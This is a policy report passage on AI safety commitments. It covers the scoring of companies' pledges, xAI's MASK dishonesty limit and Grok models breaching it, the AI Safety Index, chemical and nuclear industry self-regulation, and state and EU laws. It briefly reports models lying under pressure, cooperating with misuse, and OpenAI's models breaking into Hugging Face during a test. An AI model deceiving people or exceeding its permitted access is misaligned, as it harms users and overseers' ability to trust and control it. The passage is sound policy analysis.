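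| Report abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% | 76% | 61% |
| Do research on risks to society | 55% | 71% | 41% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% | 43% | 33% |

The line on model weights has two figures because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. Its abstract gives an average of 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero. But its detailed scores give Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23 per cent and leave ten companies on zero. Model weights had the worst result with either figure.

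Companies scored highest on identifying AI-generated content, but the average was inflated because those that make no audio or image models received full marks for having nothing to label. The eight that do make such models averaged 84 per cent, still the highest for any commitment. On model weights, the researchers instead gave zeros to companies that largely don't develop models, though they acknowledge that the commitment made little sense for those companies.

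The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the first group's two-month head start explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Six of the seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and averaged 74 per cent. Inflection, the seventh, scored 37 per cent. The study can't separate the effects of signing early, belonging to the forum, and being a large developer with staff to write safety documents.

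It also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' abilities, but they had strong commercial reasons to do that anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered every danger on the White House list, and only they had agreements giving the US government's AI safety institute access to their models. These steps are more demanding, so they are better evidence of effort, though both companies might have taken them without the pledge.

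The rubric also doesn't account for timing. A safety report published three months after launch earns the same point as one published on launch day. OpenAI received full marks for testing in 2024, even though it rushed its GPT-4o tests that year.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more exact. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, lists the sixteen original signatories and what each had to do. By the next summit, in France in February 2025, each company would publish a safety framework that:

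- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them;
- explained how the company would keep risks below those thresholds;
- described what the company would do if a model reached one.

In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They could change their approach if they publicly explained why. The text also says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, a standard that phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" hardly meet.

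The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the companies just after the deadline. It reported in a press release carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), that ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil every part of the promise in public. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The group considered even OpenAI's and Microsoft's thresholds vague and incomplete.

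The grades are one small group's opinion, but it is easy to check whether a company published a framework. Ten of the original signatories were among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR counted at the end of 2025. The six signatories missing from that count were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Some may not have been building models advanced enough for the promise to matter much, but that is a weaker excuse for Mistral and Z.ai, which sell general-purpose models and still had no published framework in the summer of 2026.

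### xAI's limit on lying

Most frameworks set their limits in words, but xAI chose a number, which makes it easier to check whether the company kept to it.

xAI had published only a draft of its safety framework by the Seoul deadline, and the full version came out in August 2025, six months late. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, its most advanced model, without a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had also released earlier versions without published safety tests. The xAI *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the model's release.

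Under its new framework, xAI required any model to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK before release. The test asks the model about a fact when it has a reason to lie, for example after telling it to defend a company. It then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure.

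This limit was lenient, since a model could lie on 49 per cent of the questions and still pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of AI causing a catastrophe by acting against its developers. That is largely fair, because a model that distorts the truth for an employer isn't necessarily planning to act against its developers. But even a poorly chosen limit can be used to check whether a company follows its own rules.

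About a week later, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer every question that didn't show a clear intent to do harm. The company argued that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns", since the model was for coding and wasn't expected to be widely used as a general assistant.

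The argument has some merit, because a coding model that lies to a journalist about politics probably does little damage, but the rule made no exception for coding models. In the same card, xAI says that people can use the model for general chat, and gives this as its reason for running the usual tests. The card doesn't mention the one-in-two limit. If xAI thought the limit shouldn't apply to specialised models, it could have said so in the framework a week earlier.

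xAI's other test results for the model also looked better than an outsider's. The company reported that the model answered almost none of the harmful requests in its main test, even when users tried to trick it. Microsoft sold access to the model even though *Grok Code Fast 1*, its page for cloud customers, reports that the model was less safe than others Microsoft had evaluated and offered in the same way, with a higher risk of producing harmful content and being tricked.

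The table follows xAI's results on MASK since then.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Below one in two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 Aug 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 Aug 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 Sep 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Only with reasoning |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 Apr 2026 | 27% | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 Jul 2026 | 0.67%, new grading | Yes |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 Aug 2026 | 1.90%, new grading | Yes |

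Within a month, xAI exceeded its limit again with Grok 4 Fast when users switched off the model's reasoning, according to figures in Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. xAI's revised *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from the end of December, kept the same limit and still made no exceptions.

Later xAI models were well below the framework's limit on dishonesty. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a clear improvement in honesty, but the model cooperated in 32 per cent of test cases where a customer's instructions encouraged misuse, twice the rate for Grok 4. xAI calls this a side effect of training the model to follow instructions better. The framework's only other numerical limit was for restricted questions about biology and chemistry, so nothing in it required xAI to fix this before release.

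The most recent figures come from a version of MASK that xAI changed itself. According to xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), the new grading no longer counts a false answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is a sensible correction, since playing a role isn't lying. But xAI has not published results under both methods for the same model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall from 27 to 0.67 per cent is due to the model rather than the grading. xAI also describes the result as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", which is much weaker than a condition for release. It had issued another version of its framework two weeks before.

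xAI now publishes its cards sooner. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reports that the company, by then part of SpaceX, launched Grok 4.5 on 9 July without a card. The card is dated five days later. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) appeared in August, and xAI corrected several of its safety results, including the one for MASK, within a week.

### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

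The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest comparison of AI companies about every six months. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Only one indicator deals directly with the Seoul commitments, though four others assess the frameworks the companies promised there.

The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results and two of the six areas. The winter scores are from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025). An A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2.

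| Company | Overall grade | Score | Score, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | D | F |
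| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, which could easily happen if one reviewer graded more strictly. xAI's score fell by almost half, which is much harder to explain that way. The reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release, which fits the history of its MASK limit.

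Signing the Seoul commitments did not reliably predict a company's grade. xAI and Mistral signed in 2024 and both received failing grades, while Alibaba Cloud, which was not an original signatory, scored higher than either.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous levels. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the panel calling this "moving the goalposts". The finding is clearly right about Anthropic but needs qualifying for OpenAI, which still promised to halt work on the most dangerous models.

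A retreat by all four companies is more worrying than a retreat by one. The Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach, but their core promise was to stop if they couldn't keep risks below their own thresholds. If that promise now depends on what rivals do, each company can cite the others as its reason to continue.

### Why a good grade may not mean less harm

All these assessments reward companies for publishing documents, because documents are most of what an outsider can see. Publishing them is useful, since nobody can hold a company to a test or limit it hasn't described. But the grades measure how good a company's written policies are much better than they measure whether the company follows them.

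Meta shows that a company's credit for keeping a pledge can differ widely from its conduct. Wang and colleagues gave it the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations. Their evidence covers 2024, when Meta's own safety staff objected to its romantic chatbots, according to court documents. Meta ranks fourth overall in the Summer 2026 index, but on current harms, which include safety test results and the company's handling of incidents, it ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which has published a safety framework.

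The index also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. The index came out in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The reviewers had evidence that OpenAI ran many tests, but little evidence of how safely it ran them.

Who chooses the indicators also matters. The Future of Life Institute, which chose them, campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, announced the index by saying that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff". Companies gain credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, though a company could reject that statement and still be careful with its models. The reviewers are mostly academics, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but they choose how much weight to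 give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential.

Other graders have been more open about their reasoning. Wang and colleagues published a justification for every score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) did the same for 780 scores across twelve frameworks, with quotations and suggested improvements. A company that disputes one of those scores can point to the passage it thinks the graders misread.

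The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) warns that self-governance and voluntary disclosure are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China also already regulated advanced AI, so its companies had less need for rules of their own. A low grade for Z.ai or DeepSeek may therefore be weaker evidence of how the company behaves than the same grade for xAI.

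Finally, the grades go out of date as quickly as the models do. The summer index used evidence up to 3 June, before xAI released Grok 4.5 and two months before OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra. By the time the institute publishes its next edition, OpenAI may have replaced the framework that the reviewers graded.

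## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

The oldest frontier safety framework dates from 2023, which is too recent for anyone to know whether such promises prevent disasters. The American chemical and nuclear industries began regulating themselves decades earlier, each after a serious accident, so they have a much longer record. Chemical companies that joined their industry's programme cut pollution no faster than those that stayed out. Nuclear plants became safer after their owners began to inspect one another, although a strong regulator also oversaw the plants.

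### How Responsible Care worked

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster also hurt other chemical companies, because most of the public didn't distinguish between them. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian companies had started four years earlier.

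Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, emergencies and worker safety. The codes specified which procedures a company should have but not what results it should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have met this requirement by using less office paper.

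Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for neglecting the codes. It relied on offers of help and pressure from other executives, an approach that one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox tested whether this gentle approach worked. American law requires larger factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below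 that level.

Large companies and well-known ones were more likely to be members, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to be members.

After 1990, the average yearly cut in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points among companies outside Responsible Care, and by less than 2 points among members. Measured against similar plants, members also improved slightly more slowly than non-members. The gap was about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. The study is therefore weak evidence that the programme did harm, but fairly good evidence that it didn't bring a large benefit.

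Companies chose whether to join, so a simple comparison of members and non-members could mislead. If the companies that joined found pollution unusually hard to cut, the programme would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. They used data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001.

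An earlier draft of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Suppose local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Membership becomes more attractive to Dow as a whole, and if Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana joins too. The pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change pollution in Louisiana, so researchers can use it to separate the effect of membership from the effect of the Louisiana plant's own problems.

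With this method, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this increase would cancel more than three years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain. The draft, which covered fewer plants, found no average effect in most versions of the analysis, but a few showed a 7 to 9 per cent increase in air pollution relative to a plant's size. The method also assumes that a company doesn't use what it learns at one plant to clean up another, but if Dow did that, the programme would probably look better than it was.

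Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they still found a reduction, but of only 0.66 accidents.

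The contrast between pollution and accidents makes sense if companies acted mainly in their own interest. An explosion costs the plant's owner a lot of money and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract less notice. Shared advice may have helped companies prevent accidents they already wanted to avoid. Cutting emissions would have meant spending money for other people's benefit, and nobody checked whether they did.

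### Why poor performers joined

When outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones, a programme tends to attract companies with something to hide, a problem economists call adverse selection. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) explains that a heavily polluting company could cite its membership of Responsible Care after an accident or in a lawsuit as evidence that it followed accepted practice. It could have this protection without spending much on cleaner production, because nobody inspected it or was likely to expel it. It might even make less effort than before, since activists and officials would put less pressure on it.

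Poor performers also make membership less valuable to other companies. A small, clean company gains little from joining a group that includes some of the industry's worst polluters, and joining may harm its reputation. Lenox thinks the programme survived because a few large companies, such as Dow and DuPont, had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they kept supporting it anyway.

Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes in 2003, using data on more than 4,000 companies in industries that included chemicals, textiles and paper. Dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one programme, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsions prevented adverse selection, and Lenox describes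 this explanation as speculation. But it is plausible, because a company that expects to fail an inspection and lose its membership has little reason to join.

Expulsion is close to the harshest penalty a trade association can use. Fines could break competition law, and a company that dislikes the rules can leave. Expulsion therefore works only if customers, insurers or officials treat members better than non-members.

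### Outside auditors made little difference

The association later added the independent checks that its critics had called for. When Lenox presented new research in 2002, defenders of the programme replied that it had already replaced its old codes and introduced security rules with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member had to hire accredited auditors, with first audits due by the end of 2007. Members must renew their certificates every three years.

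*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members and non-members before and after the introduction of third-party certification, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

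The most likely reason for these results is that the auditors checked companies' management systems rather than their emissions. According to an earlier version of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a company needed a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. The certificate didn't require any particular level of emissions, so a company with a well-documented system could pass even if its plant polluted heavily.

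Laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002. By the time the auditors arrived, non-members therefore had to do most of the same things, which also left members less room to outperform them.

Certification is sometimes useful. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, a similar international standard, which found that certified facilities cut pollution more than others. But those facilities chose to seek certification, whereas the chemical association imposed its audits on every member, including those that had joined mainly for the reputation.

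### How nuclear plants inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for stricter regulation and told the industry to set and police its own standards as well. That December, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees (1994) writes in *Hostages of Each Other* that each company had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. He describes how the companies came to understand that the worst-run plant in the country could ruin them all, and gave up much of their independence.

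The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO's methods to find out whether oil companies could copy them. According to *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the commission's report, INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff of other utilities who joined for that one inspection.

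An INPO inspection took five to six weeks, including two at the plant. The team examined maintenance, training and how staff dealt with mistakes, and watched operators respond to simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want managers to treat safety as box-ticking. It also matched the industry's salaries so it could hire people who knew as much about running a plant as the staff they were inspecting. The utilities funded INPO, whose 2010 budget was $99 million.

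INPO gave each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every plant's grade. About 40 per cent of plants received a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent received a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the result to the others on the spot. A 5 led to a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all attendees, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

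The private meeting made chief executives pay attention to details they would normally leave to others. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units, which his fellow executives wouldn't ask him about.

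### Insurance, the regulator and Peach Bottom

A poor grade also cost money. Nuclear utilities insure their plants against damage and interruptions through a company they own together. Its staff could read INPO's grades, and it charged well-run plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from someone else. No utility had ever tried, and if one had, the insurer's board would probably have discussed ending its cover.

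The utilities also share the cost of harm to the public. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a serious accident at one plant can lead to charges for the owners of all the others, which the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls retrospective premiums. The nuclear power blogger Devanney calls the arrangement a "suicide pact". Each utility therefore has a direct financial interest in how the others run their plants, as well as an interest in the industry's reputation.

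According to a 2011 presentation by Wallace, some members resisted INPO for its first five years, until a review by senior executives strengthened its powers. INPO's most important test came at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania.

From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, including operators asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't respond well enough, so INPO sent more inspectors and sharper letters. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. A panel of industry figures assembled by INPO condemned the company's plan to reopen, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

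The commission treats Peach Bottom as the moment when INPO proved its power, after which no utility could assume that INPO would back down. But INPO could not close the plant itself, and its pressure worked partly because the NRC did. The pressure also worked slowly, with more than three years passing between the first reports and the change of management.

### How much credit INPO deserves

By 2011 American nuclear plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and the rate of radiation accidents was about a sixth of what it had been. The commission thinks INPO contributed to these improvements. Rees goes further and treats INPO as a surprising success.

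Researchers cannot measure INPO's effect the way they measured Responsible Care's, because all the utilities joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison, and because the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. The case for INPO depends on the history of particular plants, such as Peach Bottom, and on the views of people in the industry, many of whom worked with INPO and had reason to think well of it.

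Confidentiality makes independent judgement even harder, because the public, including people who live near a plant, can't see INPO's grades or inspection reports. INPO also removes the plant's name when it shares a lesson with other plants. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued the NRC for copies of INPO's reports on incidents and lost in 1992. The Union of Concerned Scientists has complained that INPO and the NRC did not inspect some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

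INPO argues that secrecy encourages honesty, because staff may admit mistakes to visiting colleagues more readily if they don't expect the press to report them. This argument is reasonable only because INPO also meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. If only the industry knew about these problems, members could agree to overlook one another's failures.

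### Four conditions for effective self-governance

The main differences between the two programmes suggest four conditions under which an industry can police itself.

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inspection of what companies actually do | Self-assessment at first, then compulsory audits of management systems from 2005 | A visiting team examines each plant every two years |
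| Consequences for failure | The association could expel members but had never done so by 2000 | Embarrassment before fellow chief executives, higher premiums and, at Peach Bottom, lost jobs |
| Shared losses from one member's accident | Damage to the industry's reputation | Damage to reputation, plus a share of the bill |
| Credible law in the background | No regulator enforced the codes | The NRC could close a plant |

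We can't tell from two industries how much each condition matters, because INPO met all four and Responsible Care at first met only part of one. The certification studies help a little, because they cover a period when Responsible Care added outside auditors without much change in penalties, and emissions didn't measurably improve. Inspection alone is apparently not enough, at least when inspectors look mainly at procedures.

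Shared losses seem to explain why companies set up a programme better than they explain whether companies keep to it. Bhopal damaged the whole chemical industry, yet members of the industry's programme still neglected their emissions. King and Lenox suggest this is because an association can protect its members' reputation by changing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. By contrast, a nuclear utility can't use better publicity to avoid its share of an accident's cost.

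Short and Toffel (2010) provide broader evidence for the importance of credible law. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, they studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to follow through, although they needed to improve the most. They conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement.

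They also found that facilities kept their promises better when they made them without an explicit threat of punishment. This fits the idea that some companies promise whatever will end an immediate threat. Regular inspections by a regulator may therefore do more good than a warning that produces a hurried pledge.

The Deepwater Horizon commission gives examples of what can happen without such a regulator. In 2004 the American financial regulator let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market. Electricity companies persuaded the government to rely on their voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way, releasing more than a billion gallons of ash. The commission chose these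 cases as warnings, so we can't use them to estimate how often voluntary programmes fail.

Its figures on offshore drilling are more informative. From 2004 to 2009, workers on oil and gas rigs died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies worked in both places, so differences in rules and safety culture probably explain much of the gap. In the United States, the oil industry's trade association wrote many of the safety standards the government adopted and also lobbied against stricter regulation. An industry representative told the commission that those standards had increasingly become the "lowest common denominator". The commission therefore wanted any new inspection body to be separate from the industry's lobbyists, as INPO is.

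Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes have a similar set of features: an outside threat, clear and impartial evaluation, and a regular way to discuss and change the rules. The last mattered less to nuclear plants, whose technology changed slowly, than it would to an industry whose products change every few weeks.

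### Where AI differs

AI is well suited to INPO's methods in one respect. Fewer companies build the most advanced models than ran American nuclear plants in 2011, so their chief executives could easily meet in one room. They could also find out quickly if one of the companies was careless.

AI companies compete for the same customers, while most nuclear utilities did not. James Ellis, a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), lists this among the "real industry differences" in a presentation about copying INPO's model. Utilities served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from one another. An OpenAI engineer on loan to inspect Anthropic would see research that is very valuable to OpenAI. Anthropic has already removed evidence from METR's public assessment because it could help rivals. AI inspectors would therefore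 have to come from outside the competing companies, as the embedded evaluators at OpenAI do, and enough people with the right knowledge may be hard to find.

AI companies don't share one another's losses the way nuclear utilities do. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, other AI companies paid nothing, and some may have gained customers. A severe accident would probably bring stricter rules for everyone, but that is much less certain than a charge set by law. A shared insurance fund could give AI companies a similar interest in their rivals' safety, though insurers would first need a way to estimate the risk.

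AI's hazards also change much faster. A reactor is nearly the same machine from one inspection to the next. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about a hundredfold in the two years between INPO's visits. An INPO inspection takes five to six weeks, almost as long as the usual gap between releases at OpenAI or Anthropic. Inspectors at an AI company would have to work there continuously and examine how it makes decisions, instead of judging a finished product every two years. The White House accord of September 2026 led six companies to agree to hire outside auditors, but an auditor who checks only whether a company has a safety process could repeat the chemical industry's mistake.

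Companies' performance is also harder to measure in AI than in the chemical and nuclear industries. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law made companies report their emissions in pounds, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nuclear inspectors can count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses. AI researchers have no agreed measure of how close a model came to causing a disaster, and companies can change the tests they use, as xAI did with its test of dishonesty. An AI chief executive who receives a poor grade could fairly argue that the test was wrong. Without good measures, adverse selection is also more likely, because a careless company can sign the same pledge as a careful one and look much like it.

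Finally, American AI companies can lose customers to Chinese models, whereas American utilities don't compete with Chinese reactors. Stricter rules in a domestic scheme would raise its members' costs without binding their foreign rivals. In its proposals for the oil industry, the commission noted that the government could make membership of a safety institute a condition of drilling in public waters. A similar rule requiring AI companies to join an inspection scheme before they sell their models in a country could be a partial remedy. It would go further than the current laws on safety frameworks and would cover foreign companies that sell access to their models there, but it would do little about models that anyone can download.

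## Laws that hold companies to their own safety frameworks

Before California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, an American AI company that ignored its own frontier safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. Under the law, each company still writes its own framework but must follow it, and the state can sue if it doesn't. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a related scheme with much larger fines.

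### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or have begun to. Most of the duties, and all the state's fines, apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

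- publish a framework that covers its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses internally;
- follow that framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons;
- publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model no later than its release, including a summary of the risk assessments (a system card is enough);
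- send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish them for going to the authorities.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

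SB 53 does not directly prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model. The company has to hold a model back only if its own framework requires it, and it can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes its reasons.

SB 53's deadline for model reports is the clearest improvement on voluntary promises. California could now fine a large developer for a delay like those before the first model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. But xAI, which SB 53 almost certainly covers, launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026, five days before the date on its model card. Unless xAI published the required information elsewhere by launch day, it probably broke the rule. There is no public sign that California took action.

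The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it. Gallagher argues that this does little to deter companies as large as Anthropic, whose revenue was reportedly close to $20 billion a year when she wrote. At that rate, Anthropic took in $1 million in less than half an hour. But a court could find several violations in one case, and a lawsuit would also damage a company's reputation.

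### How California would find out about a violation

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

SB 53's whistleblower protection is also narrow, covering only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that the company had skipped a safeguard would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed the group it protects.

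Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones leave people exposed to serious risks. It proposes trusting companies to design their own safety practices and giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. So far California has relied more on trust than on verification, and the report acknowledges that the state needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first annual summary of incidents in 2027, but without naming the companies.

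### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The table compares the act with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, based partly on the comparison in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Published July 2025; fines possible under the AI Act since August 2026 |
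| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Nearly the same definition | Usually above 10^25 operations, plus others the EU designates |
| Harms covered | Weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by AI, loss of control | Similar | These, plus harms such as mass manipulation and violations of rights |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
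| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly for safety staff | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but it sets out one way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act makes compulsory for the most capable models. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the largest EU fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The European Commission does not appear to have fined an AI company under these rules yet.

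American legislators have disagreed most about outside audits. CSIS reports that early versions of the RAISE Act required them and that California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, but neither requirement survived. Companies in both states only have to say whether they used outside evaluators. In mid-2026 Illinois enacted SB 315 (KPMG, 2026), which requires independent audits of large frontier developers, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. By mid-September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had also signed bills relating to independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

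### Anthropic's two documents

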